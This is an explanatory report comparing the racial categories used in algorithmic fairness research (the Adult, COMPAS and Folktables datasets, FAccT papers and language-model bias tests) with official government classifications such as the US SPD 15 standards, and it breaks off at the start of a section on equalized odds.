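# How algorithmic fairness research classifies race, compared with official government classifications

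## Racial categories in fairness tests and in government statistics

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies whether software that makes or guides decisions about people treats different groups alike. These decisions include who gets a loan, a job interview, a place in a medical programme or release on bail. Race, sex and age are among the attributes researchers examine most. To study race, they need a racial label for each person in their data, so someone has to choose the labels and decide how to assign them.

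Governments have classified people by race for much longer than fairness researchers have. The United States has recorded race in every census since 1790, and since 1977 a single standard has set the categories for federal agencies. The current standard has seven categories, each with a written definition, and lets a person choose several, whereas fairness researchers often compare two groups, such as Black and white people, or two unnamed groups.

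A racial schema is a set of racial labels together with the rule that assigns people to them. Two schemas can have the same labels but different rules. For example, one record may carry the label "Black" because a patient ticked a box, and another because a police officer guessed a driver's race by sight. Some people would get the label under one rule but not the other. An official classification is a racial or ethnic schema that a government prescribes for its own statistics or for legal reporting. A binary schema has exactly two named groups, either Black/white, white/non-white or Black/non-Black. An abstract schema leaves the groups unnamed, so a researcher writes A = 0 and A = 1 and reasons about any two groups.

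### Race as a variable in a fairness test

A researcher who tests a bank's loan-approval algorithm for racial fairness needs to know each applicant's race, the algorithm's decision and the true outcome. Race, written A, is the protected attribute (called the "sensitive attribute" in some papers), which defines the groups whose results the test compares. The decision is D, with D = 1 for an approval, and the outcome is Y, with Y = 1 for someone who would repay. The bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so researchers usually run such tests on past records where they know Y.

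A group fairness metric is a number that compares an algorithm's decisions or errors between groups. One common metric measures the distance from demographic parity, which holds when all groups have the same selection rate:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), for every pair of groups a and b

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability of approval for a person in group a. If the bank approves half of its white applicants, it must also approve half of its Black applicants, regardless of their finances.

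Some people think that is the wrong demand, because it takes no account of who would repay. Equal true positive rates is a condition that does:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), for every pair of groups a and b

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm correctly identifies. Here it is the share of good borrowers who get their loan. Under this condition the bank may approve groups at different rates, but good borrowers must have the same chance of approval in every group. In both cases the metric is the gap between the two rates, usually in percentage points.

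The following table has invented figures for 1,400 applicants. Its last row treats the Black and Asian applicants as one group.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Would repay | Approved among those who would repay | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| Black | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Asian | 200 | 140 | 70% | 150 | 135 | 90% |
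| Non-white | 400 | 200 | 50% | 250 | 185 | 74% |

To run a two-group test on these records, a researcher has to reduce three groups to two, by either merging or filtering. Merging recodes several groups as one, for example by labeling everyone who is not white as "non-white". Filtering deletes the records of people outside the groups being compared.

The bank passes when Black and Asian applicants are merged into one non-white group. White and non-white applicants then have the same selection rate, and their true positive rates differ by one percentage point. The non-white selection rate is the average of the Black and Asian rates, weighted by group size: (200 × 30% + 200 × 70%) / 400 = 50%. It therefore depends on the racial makeup of the area around the bank. If there were 300 Black and 100 Asian applicants and each group's selection rate stayed the same, the non-white rate would be 40%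 and the bank would fail, even though the algorithm had not changed.

If the researcher filters the data by dropping the 200 Asian applicants and comparing only Black and white applicants, the gap becomes 20 points in selection rates and 25 points in true positive rates. The bank could reject every Asian applicant without changing either number. Filtering only the test data doesn't affect how the algorithm was trained, but filtering the training data produces an algorithm trained without the dropped group.

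A test can also keep all three groups. With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and one way to summarize them is to report the largest gap. Here that is 40 points on both metrics, between Asian and Black applicants, a pair that neither two-group test compares. The same 1,400 decisions therefore give a selection gap of 0, 20 or 40 points, depending on the grouping. The formulas don't determine which grouping to use, because they take the values of A as given.

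### The American standard from 1977 to 2024

Most of the field's datasets and papers come from the United States, where the official classification is Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15). The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, developed it with other agencies in 1977. The government had taken on new duties to enforce civil rights laws and wanted data on race that was consistent across departments (Office of Management and Budget, 2024).

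*Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the original list of four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate pair of ethnic categories covered "Hispanic origin" and "Not of Hispanic origin". Agencies were to use these categories for civil rights compliance, programme and grant administration, and statistics. A person of mixed descent was given "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", which was not necessarily the one that person would have picked.

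Criticism of the categories grew after the 1990 census, mostly on the ground that they no longer reflected the country's diversity. In 1997 the Office split the Asian or Pacific Islander category into Asian and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, which raised the number of races from four to five. It kept the Hispanic question separate and let people mark more than one race. It also made self-identification the preferred way to assign people to categories, with an observer's judgement as the fallback where observation was more practical.

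More than two decades of American data follow the 1997 version, but researchers cannot use those data directly in the formulas above, which are simplest when each person has one value of A. Respondents may tick one or more of five race boxes, which gives 31 possible answers, and the Hispanic question doubles that to 62. Civil rights monitoring usually puts all Hispanic people in one group, whatever their race, and sorts everyone else by race. This convention is sensible, but someone has to apply it after the respondents have answered.

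The bigger problem was that many Hispanic respondents did not see themselves in the list of races. According to the Office of Management and Budget, 43.5 per cent of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. "Some Other Race" is an option on the census form but not a category in the official standard, so these respondents had no usable race under that standard.

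In March 2024 the Office replaced the two questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" There are now seven minimum categories, all on the same footing, and the instruction is to select all that apply. Someone who selects only Hispanic or Latino has given a complete answer. Forms may no longer suggest that some of the categories are races and others ethnicities. In shortened form, the definitions are:

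- American Indian or Alaska Native: origins among the original peoples of the Americas, from north to south
- Asian: origins among the original peoples of East, Southeast, South or Central Asia
- Black or African American: origins in one of Africa's "Black racial groups"
- Hispanic or Latino: a culture or origin that is Spanish or Latin American, with Mexican, Cuban and Puerto Rican among the examples
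- Middle Eastern or North African: origins among the original peoples of either region
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander: origins among the original peoples of the Pacific Islands, including Hawaii, Guam and Samoa
- White: origins among the original peoples of Europe

The US Office of Management and Budget defines five of its categories by descent from the "original peoples" of a region. But its definition of Hispanic or Latino includes culture as well as origin, and its definition of Black contains the word "Black". Some people fit two definitions without having mixed parentage in the ordinary sense. For example, a family from Spain has European origins and a Spanish culture, so it fits both White and Hispanic or Latino. The Office declined to publish a full list matching every nationality to a category, so respondents decide in such cases.

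The Middle Eastern or North African category is the only new one. The 1997 standard counted people in this category as white. Commenters asked the Office to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese by name. It refused because, in the Census Bureau's 2015 National Content Test, most respondents who identified with those groups had not chosen the new category when they could. The test covered 1.2 million housing units and followed up about 75,000 of the responses with second interviews.

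The same experiment supplied the main evidence for the single question, which sharply reduced the use of "Some Other Race" among Hispanic respondents. The strongest concern about the single question was that many Afro-Latinos, people who are both Black and Latino, might tick only Hispanic, which would lower the count of Black Latinos. The National Content Test found no significant difference in the Afro-Latino estimate between the two formats. But in a smaller set of interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only Hispanic or Latino on the combined question, although they had chosen both categories at recruitment. The Office adopted the single question and listed the matter for further research. The large test is better evidence about national totals, but the interviews show that the layout of a form can change which group a person is counted in.

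Even one sentence of instructions can change how people report their race. A working group of federal statisticians recommended adding a note telling respondents that they may report more than one group. Later testing found that the note substantially reduced the number of people who did so, and the Office of Management and Budget left it out.

The other large change is that agencies must now by default offer boxes for groups more specific than the main official categories. Under Asian, for example, the form lists Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with a space for any other group. American Indian or Alaska Native has a write-in space and no required boxes. The Office picked the largest groups in the 2020 census because small samples make it hard to detect differences between groups and easy to identify individuals. An agency can ask for an exemption if the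 benefit of the extra detail would not justify the burden or the risk to privacy, but it must still collect data on the seven main categories.

People can choose any combination of the seven categories, which gives 127 possible answers even before the finer detail, so one person can still have several values of A. The Office accepts more than one way of presenting such data. An agency can count people in every category they chose, which makes the groups overlap and the totals exceed the population. It can also put everyone with several answers into one "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group. Some commenters objected to this second method because it lumps together people who have little in common, the same objection that is made to merging groups in other settings.

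### What the categories are for

The Office is fairly explicit about the limits of its list. The list is meant to provide a "common language" so that agencies collect data on race in the same way and can compare the results. Its intended uses are federal statistics, programme administration and civil rights compliance reporting.

In *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, the Office of Management and Budget calls its categories "socio-political constructs" and not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Agencies may not use them to determine who is eligible for a federal programme, and the standard does not require any agency to collect data on race. The Office adds in its longer notice that the American Indian or Alaska Native category does not measure tribal enrolment or the legal status of tribes.

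SPD 15 binds federal agencies, so a computer scientist who compares white with non-white borrowers does not violate it. The Office chose its seven categories to make records comparable, after considerable testing and more than 20,000 public comments, and nowhere presents them as the right groups for judging an algorithm. It turned down requests for separate Caribbean and sub-Saharan African categories, for a split between South and Southeast Asians, and for a category for descendants of people enslaved in the United States. Commenters, including civil rights groups, disagreed about the last request, and the Office asked for more research.

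### The standard since 2025

The 2024 version is officially in force, but the second Trump administration has slowed its implementation, and the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to put the new question in its largest survey in 2027.

Agencies originally had until 28 September 2025 to submit plans for the change and until 28 March 2029 to complete it. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget extended both deadlines by six months, to 28 March 2026 and 28 September 2029, but stated that the standard's provisions "continue to be in effect". In March 2026 it extended the deadline for plans again, to 28 March 2027, and did not change the deadline for completion.

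In December 2025, between the two extensions, Mark Calabria, the chief statistician at the Office, told a meeting of statistical associations that the administration was reviewing the 2024 standard and how the previous administration had approved it. Michigan Public's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* quotes him as saying that the review was at its very beginning and did not prejudge any outcome. He also said that the delay gave agencies more time "while we review".

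On 11 May 2026, the Census Bureau announced that the 2027 American Community Survey would use the 1997 standard. The Bureau had planned to introduce the new question in this survey, its largest, which goes to a sample of households every year. Its stated reason for the change, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), was the latest extension of the deadline for agencies' plans. That explanation is weak, because Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Bureau was still confirming the new question in April, after the extension. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the 2024 standard, told the outlet that the reversal seemed to have no possible reason except the administration's policy priorities.

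Opponents of the new standard have given their own reasons, which the administration has not formally adopted. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy agenda for a conservative administration, called for a review out of concern that the new data could be "skewed to bolster progressive political agendas". The Center for Renewing America, a think tank that the Office's current director founded, went further in May 2026. It argued that officially sorting citizens by race makes racial targets and racially drawn voting districts possible, and that finer categories only generate more grievances. Better measurement would not answer this objection to classification itself, whereas supporters of the standard mostly argue about accuracy.

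### The proposal to drop race from the census

In September 2026 the dispute moved from which categories to use to whether the census should ask about race at all. The Census Bureau (2026) published a proposed rule on 10 September that would restrict demographic questions on the form that goes to every household and end the question on race and ethnicity. A separate part of the rule would change who counts as a resident, leaving out most foreign citizens without a green card.

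The Census Bureau's main argument, made in its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), is that the sole constitutional purpose of the count is to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and that race has no bearing on this. The Bureau concludes that the count should be "colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort it. It also cites efficiency. According to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the Bureau expects that more people would answer a shorter form and that existing government records would reduce the need for some questions. The proposal would not end federal data on race, since the American Community Survey and other surveys could still ask about it.

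Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. Even if apportionment is the only use the Constitution names, officials and courts have long used the race counts for other purposes, above all drawing voting districts and enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The Latino legal organisation MALDEF (2026) told the Bureau that its voting rights cases depend on reliable census data, and that the rule as a whole would worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. A sample survey is a poor replacement for these counts because drawing districts requires figures for very small areas.

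Removing the race question from the census would also weaken health statistics. A racial group's death rate is the number of deaths recorded on death certificates divided by the group's population in the census, so without census race data there is no firm denominator. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports this argument from Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, who also argues that most government and private surveys check their samples against the census. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* makes the same argument about the denominator. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns of "significant costs and huge risk" for the many industries that rely on market research.

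The objection most relevant to racial schemas concerns who assigns race. Civil rights advocates told Contreras that a move to government records would give officials more power to determine people's race and would make the data less accurate, though they did not estimate the error. The 2024 standard supports their position on method, since it calls for self-report wherever possible and treats record matching as a substitute where self-report is not possible. The Bureau already combines records to determine race when it works with administrative data, and it has not made clear whether that system would replace people's own answers in 2030. If it did, the census would have a different schema even with the same seven labels, because records rather than respondents' answers would determine race.

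The Bureau extended the comment deadline from 13 October to 2 November 2026. Advocates counted more than 108,000 submissions. An outside analysis of the 52,424 that were public by mid-October found that 86 per cent opposed the proposal. Commenters are not a representative sample of the population, so this is evidence of organised opposition, not of public opinion. In mid-November Grossi still described the plan as a proposal, and no report of a final decision has followed. The administration must send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027. Michigan Public expects lawsuits and notes that a new president could reverse the plan after taking office in 2029.

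The United States currently has a 2024 standard with seven categories, a main annual survey that will use the 1997 questions in 2027, and a proposal for a census with no race question. A researcher who says only that a study "follows the census categories" therefore hasn't specified which categories it uses.

### England and Wales, Brazil and France

The census of England and Wales has asked for "ethnic group" since 1991. The 2021 form had 19 boxes under five headings (Asian, Black, Mixed or Multiple, White, and Other), and each person was to tick one. Someone with a white parent and a Black Caribbean parent would tick "White and Black Caribbean", whereas an American would tick two boxes. The single answer is convenient for researchers who need one value of the protected attribute A per person. However, the labels are hard to apply in other countries. There is no Hispanic category, Arab comes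 under Other, and Roma and Irish Travellers come under White. The named boxes under Asian are Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese, so a finding about "Asian" applicants in London concerns a rather different population from one in Los Angeles, where many would be Filipino, Korean or Vietnamese.

Brazil's census has five categories for "colour or race": *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, for people of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (indigenous). Most of these are words for colour, and siblings with the same ancestry can reasonably give different answers. In 2022 *parda* was the largest group, with about 45 per cent of the population, against 43 per cent for *branca* and 10 per cent for *preta*. The Statute of Racial Equality of 2010 merges two of these categories, defining the Black population (*população negra*) as everyone who declares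 themselves *preta* or *parda*, which is more than half of the country. The census relies on self-declaration alone, but many universities and public employers with racial quotas also have a panel check the declaration against the candidate's appearance, because the quotas are meant for people whom others see as Black.

France has no official racial classification. A 1978 data protection law forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic origin or race, because the Constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. The ruling still allowed the use of objective facts such as a person's name, nationality or place of birth. French statisticians therefore use nationality and country of birth, and in some surveys the birthplace of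 a person's parents. These are only rough proxies for race in a fairness test. A Black woman from Martinique, born in France to parents also born in France, would look the same in such data as a white woman from Lyon.

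## The categories that published fairness papers use, and why

Few algorithmic fairness researchers copy an official classification of race. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from a leading conference in the field and found none that used the US census race categories exactly. Researchers who named any groups mostly compared Black people with white people.

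### Sixty papers from one conference

Abdu and colleagues took every paper from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and searched the abstracts for words such as "fair", "bias", "discriminatory", "disparate" and "parity". Of the matching papers, they kept those that contained "race", "racial" or "racism", then removed by hand those that used the words in another sense. That left 65 papers, from which they dropped five extended abstracts because these have too little room to explain a choice of categories.

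Abdu did all the coding. For each paper this meant recording the racial categories, the treatment of multiracial people and any reason the researchers gave for their choice. Abdu also went through the papers line by line to note how they described race and which values they appealed to. The counts for the categories are:

| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| No racial categories | 24 |
| Abstract schema only | 12 |
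| Black/white | 11 |
| White/non-white | 3 |
| Black/non-Black | 2 |
| More than two racial groups | 8 |
| Skin tone in place of race | 2 |

The rows add up to 62 because some papers have more than one schema. The 24 papers in the first row mention race as an example or discuss it only in general terms. The other 36 formalise race, and 12 of those leave the groups unnamed. The unnamed groups usually need not be racial and could be men and women instead.

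The 24 papers that name their groups use 14 different schemas. Researchers agreed on little beyond including Black and white as categories. The eight papers with more than two racial groups use nine different lists, of which seven include Hispanic people and five include Asian people.

Four papers switch to a different set of racial categories partway through, and only one explains why. One of the other three gives results for Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown, then for Black, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown, and then for Black and White only. A reader can't tell whether the Asian and Hispanic people were counted as "Other" in the second analysis or left out of the data.

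Only 3 of the 24 papers report how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one removed them from the data. The issue was not new, because the US census has let people select more than one race since 2000.

No paper matched the census, but an exact match is a strict test. A paper with a sensible list of five or six groups would fail it by leaving out "Some Other Race" or allowing only one answer per person. Up to 16 of the 24 papers used a binary schema, which is better evidence of the distance from official practice because no official American list has ever had only two races.

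The study has other limitations. Nobody repeated Abdu's coding to check it, and the team makes no claim about papers outside the sample. They also read only the papers, so they would have missed an explanation in a supplement. It is hard to know how the choice of conference affects the findings. FAccT focuses on ethical questions, so papers at ordinary machine learning conferences may well give race less thought. But FAccT has become more self-critical since 2020, and Abdu and colleagues say that its current practices need to be re-examined.

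### The Adult dataset

Most fairness researchers get their data about people by downloading a dataset that somebody else made, usually for another purpose, and the race column comes with it. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 papers from 2014 to June 2021 and recorded 280 uses of datasets. Adult, with 84 uses, and COMPAS, with 69, made up more than half of the total.

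Adult has one row for each of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched the dataset's columns one at a time against census files and identified the source as the 1994 annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households.

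The race variable began as an official classification. In 1994 the survey recorded one race per person: White, Black, American Indian (with Aleut and Eskimo), Asian or Pacific Islander, or other. A separate question about origin identified Hispanic people. This classification matched the 1977 standard except for the "other" option.

The Adult dataset keeps the five race labels but omits the question about Hispanic origin. It has 41,762 white people, 4,685 Black people, 1,519 Asians and Pacific Islanders, 470 American Indians and 406 people under "Other". These counts include Hispanic people, but researchers have no good way to identify them. The country-of-birth column identifies someone born in Mexico but not that person's children born in Texas.

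Researchers then usually reduce the five labels to two. When AI Fairness 360, a popular IBM software package for fairness tests, loads Adult, it codes white people as 1 and everyone else as 0 by default. The "non-white" group has 7,080 people, about two-thirds of them Black. A researcher can instead keep only the Black and white rows, which removes 2,395 people. Either way, Hispanic people who gave their race as white count as white.

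### The COMPAS dataset

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The COMPAS dataset comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. They took each person's race from the sheriff's office, which used the labels black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and "Other".

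Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that these labels nearly match those in the census. They also report that Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, did not know how the county had assigned people to them. Without that rule, nobody can tell whether the sheriff's schema was close to the census schema or only had similar labels.

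ProPublica kept all six labels in its regression models but compared only two groups for its best-known result. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

The file used for that comparison contains 7,214 people. The table below shows what happens to each label under three common ways of reducing the file to two groups.

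| Label in the file | People | Filtering to Black/white | Merging to Black/non-Black | Merging to white/non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,696 | Black | Black | Non-white |
| Caucasian | 2,454 | White | Non-Black | White |
| Hispanic | 637 | Deleted | Non-Black | Non-white |
| Other | 377 | Deleted | Non-Black | Non-white |
| Asian | 32 | Deleted | Non-Black | Non-white |
| Native American | 18 | Deleted | Non-Black | Non-white |

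Among papers that use the same dataset, some exclude Hispanic defendants, some group them with white defendants and some group them with Black defendants.

Of the 69 papers using COMPAS that Simson and colleagues examined, 59 gave enough information, in the text, a supplement or published code, to reconstruct how the researchers handled race. In 38 of these, the researchers kept only some racial groups, most often African-American and Caucasian. In 20 they merged groups, and in one they kept all six labels. The result was two groups in 53 of the 59 papers. Only the paper that kept all six labels had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

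This is stronger evidence of a habit than the FAccT counts, because the researchers all started from the same six labels and did not have to reduce them to two groups. But COMPAS may exaggerate the habit, since Black and white defendants make up 85 per cent of the file. Simson and colleagues counted the handling of race only for COMPAS, so there is no matching figure for Adult. Their sample ends in June 2021 and covers only academic papers that classify people using tabular data. It also includes FAccT papers from the years Abdu studied, so the two studies are not fully independent.

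A few later papers depart from the pattern. The case study in *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) lists all six labels. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) tests five groups in turn and attributes the poor results for Asian and Native American defendants to small samples (32 and 18 rows, respectively).

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also mixes racial categories. It uses three causal methods to try to isolate the effect of race from criminal history, location and other factors. These methods estimate that risk scores are 12 to 19 per cent higher for Black people, and 5 to 9 per cent higher for Hispanic people, than for the rest of the population. A fourth method compares prediction accuracy for Black and non-Black people, so its comparison group includes Hispanic people.

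### What Folktables changed

Ding and colleagues wanted researchers to stop relying on Adult, mainly because of its $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, 88 per cent of Black Americans earned less than that, so a model could be right about most Black people in the dataset by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. To replace Adult, they released Folktables, a software package that builds datasets from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The Folktables income task has 1,664,500 records for 2018 alone. Other ready-made tasks cover employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house.

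The race variable in these tasks has nine codes:

- White alone
- Black or African American alone
- American Indian alone
- Alaska Native alone
- American Indian and Alaska Native people who fit neither of the two previous codes
- Asian alone
- Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander alone
- Some Other Race alone
- Two or More Races

The Folktables race codes cover the five races of the 1997 standard, one of them split across three codes, plus the census's "Some Other Race" and a category for people who chose more than one race. Folktables brought a nearly complete official list of races into fairness research, and multiracial people finally had a code. But that code doesn't record which races they chose, so someone who is Black and white gets the same code as someone who is Asian and white.

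The ready-made tasks still have no variable for Hispanic origin, although the survey asks about it. Researchers can add one by defining a new task, but those who use the defaults have the same gap as in Adult. Hispanic people are spread across the nine race codes, and many are in "Some Other Race". The Census Bureau has decided to keep the 1997 questions in the 2027 survey, so new data will probably have the same structure for some time.

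Ding and colleagues had nine race codes and over a million records, but they compared only white and Black people when they reported racial gaps for the whole country. An ordinary model predicted a high income more often for white people, by 17.7 percentage points. Its true positive rate was 66.5 per cent for white people and 51.7 per cent for Black people. Two groups were enough for their purpose, which was to compare fairness methods rather than to study American inequality.

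Other researchers quickly adopted Folktables. Simson and colleagues reviewed group fairness papers published in 2023 at FAccT and the International Conference on Machine Learning, and found 13 uses of Adult, 10 of Folktables and 8 of COMPAS. They recorded which datasets and protected attributes the papers used, but not how the papers grouped race. Nobody seems to have counted how many users of Folktables keep its nine race codes.

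### Newer papers and tests of language models

A search found no count of the racial categories used in papers from 2024 to 2026, either for ordinary fairness tests or for bias tests of language models. The closest study, Silva and Oduro's much larger *Whose Safety?* (2026), used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 254 papers that focus on race, more than half of them from three ethics conferences, including FAccT, that published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. This is some reason to think Abdu looked in the right place. But Silva and Oduro recorded whether a paper dealt with race and whether it named Black communities, so we can't tell from their figures whether researchers have moved away from using two racial groups.

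Individual tests of language models can at least illustrate current practice. A researcher typically gives a chatbot many similar prompts, varying the race or name of the person in them, and compares the answers.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, used four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. They left out "Multiple Races" and "Other". They asked models which group had the highest or lowest rate on measures such as poverty and unemployment, and checked the answers against American statistics. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) uses six groups (African-American, American-Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Native-Hawaiian and White) and compares them in pairs, which gives 15 comparisons.

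*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) also uses six groups, but different ones. Asians and Pacific Islanders share a label, as they did in federal standards before 1997, and there is a label for two or more races. The Census Bureau uses the same six groups in its published file of American surnames. The researchers trained classifiers to guess a library user's group from a chatbot's reply. The best classifier was right only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 16.67 per cent for random guessing.

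The categories in these three examples look more like official lists than those in most COMPAS papers, plausibly because a researcher who writes the prompts can produce as many for Native Hawaiians as for white people, so no group is too small to test. Three examples are not a trend, though, and it would be easy to find a language-model test that compares only Black and white people. All three came out after the 2024 standard, but none includes a Middle Eastern or North African group.

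### The reasons researchers give

Most researchers give no reason for their categories. Abdu and colleagues found a reason in 9 of the 24 papers with named groups, and in 13 of all 60 papers. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that in more recent work, researchers discuss racial diversity more than they used to but still pay little attention to justifying their categories.

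Some researchers explained their choice of categories, and Abdu sorted their reasons into five kinds. Five papers cited relevance to the subject, four cited available data, four cited technical limits, four cited earlier research, and three cited scientific qualities such as reliability. These numbers are too small to rank the reasons, and the reason a paper gives may not be the one that determined the choice.

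In some papers, the available data shaped the choice of categories. Rodolfa and co-authors, who worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, treated race and ethnicity as one variable because the office's records did. Lum and co-authors distrusted their court data and chose the categories that the courts had applied most consistently. Dwork and co-authors had no data on race or any other sensitive attribute, so they used the first two-valued column in the file as a stand-in. The available data explains well why a group is missing from the start, as Hispanic people are from the Adult dataset, but it can't explain why researchers with six labels in COMPAS used two.

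Some fairness methods accept only a two-valued attribute. When Friedler and co-authors compared many methods on the same datasets in 2019, they made a version of the data for these methods in which the privileged group was 1 and everyone else was 0. Anyone who includes such a method in a comparison has to do something similar. The amount of computation required can also lead researchers to use fewer racial categories. Kearns and co-authors had to search a huge number of subgroups, and kept the search manageable by protecting just two variables, the percentages of a community that were white and Black.

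Designers of such methods understandably begin with two groups, because an algorithm then has only one gap to reduce. With more groups, the designer has to decide whether to reduce the largest gap, the average gap or something else. Many methods can be extended to more groups, and Simson and colleagues want researchers who present a method with two groups for "notational convenience" to state whether it also works with more.

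**Small samples.** Borradaile and co-authors merged some categories in a study of Twitter users because several of them hardly appeared in the data. This is a real statistical problem. If n people are in a group and its selection rate is p, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the 3,696 Black defendants in COMPAS and 23 points for the 18 Native American defendants. A gap of 20 points between the two groups could easily be chance. The margins are wider for true positive rates, because these are calculated only from people who reoffended.

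For the 637 Hispanic defendants, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap of the size ProPublica found. Small numbers are a fair reason to leave out the 50 Asian and Native American defendants, but a weak reason to leave out the other 1,014 people whom a Black/white filter removes. They also can't explain why a national comparison in Folktables would include only two groups.

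In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software using six skin types from a dermatological scale. They argued that racial labels are unstable and that skin type is more precise. Two years later Yang and co-authors used skin colour in place of race, citing Buolamwini and Gebru's paper. Abdu and colleagues see this as the way a choice becomes a norm, since later researchers can simply cite those who first argued for it.

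COMPAS may well be another case, because ProPublica's famous finding was a gap between Black and white defendants, and a researcher who wants to show that a new method would have reduced that gap has to make the same comparison. Simson and colleagues speculate that researchers use two groups partly because this makes it simpler to compare methods on a common test, but they did not ask the researchers.

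**Relevance.** Borradaile and co-authors defended their categories as a simplified but reasonable picture of racial divisions in the United States. Buolamwini and Gebru justified using skin type more specifically, by arguing that camera makers set their defaults for lighter skin. Abdu and colleagues add that the history of slavery and segregation can explain why American researchers so often choose Black and white. Relevance is the only one of the five reasons that concerns the people in the data and how they might be harmed, and Abdu's team thinks every justification should centre on it.

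### The values of computer science

Abdu and colleagues think American anti-discrimination law only partly explains how fairness researchers classify race. Earlier critics, including Hanna and colleagues, had argued that researchers took their idea of race uncritically from that law. Its language was common, and 27 of the 60 papers describe racial groups as legally protected. But the law had not produced an agreed list of groups, and it doesn't explain why so many papers leave the groups unnamed or use only two.

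Their own explanation is that academic computer science rewards performance and generality. FAccT grew out of a workshop at a large machine learning conference. A method that works for any two groups applies to more problems than one designed for Black and Latino tenants in Chicago, so researchers have a reason to leave the groups unnamed. A method with fewer categories is also easier to run and to compare with other methods.

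Abdu's coding gives some support to this. Half of the papers appeal to performance (accuracy, effectiveness and efficiency), and 45 per cent appeal to justice. Papers that emphasise performance often call race a "sensitive attribute", a term from privacy research for information people would not want disclosed. Papers that emphasise justice rarely use the term and more often describe race as a matter of social status.

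The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't fully support the argument. These patterns link a paper's values to the words it uses for race, not to the number of groups it compares. The same person coded the values and the descriptions. Two-group methods and small samples could produce most of the binary schemas even if nobody in the field cared about generality. Abdu and colleagues recommend interviewing researchers, which might help distinguish between these explanations.

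The American standard has preferred self-identification since 1997, but only 4 of the 60 papers treat race as a matter of how people identify themselves. Fairness researchers mostly treat race as a basis on which other people discriminate. This gives them less reason to provide a category that fits each person, and more reason to choose groups they expect to differ in outcomes.

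## The case for leaving race abstract

A third of the FAccT papers that formalise race leave the groups unnamed. The argument for this is that a definition or theorem about an arbitrary attribute A applies to whichever groups someone later puts in. A theorist who proves something about A doesn't have to settle what race is, or whether a family from Beirut is white. Proofs about A remained valid when the Office of Management and Budget added its Middle Eastern or North African category in 2024. A Brazilian researcher can use the same result with *branca*, *preta* and *parda*, and a French one with parents' country of birth.

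### Equalized odds

A good example is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A decision rule has this property when the decision D and the attribute A are independent given the outcome Y. For a bank that approves or rejects loans, this means

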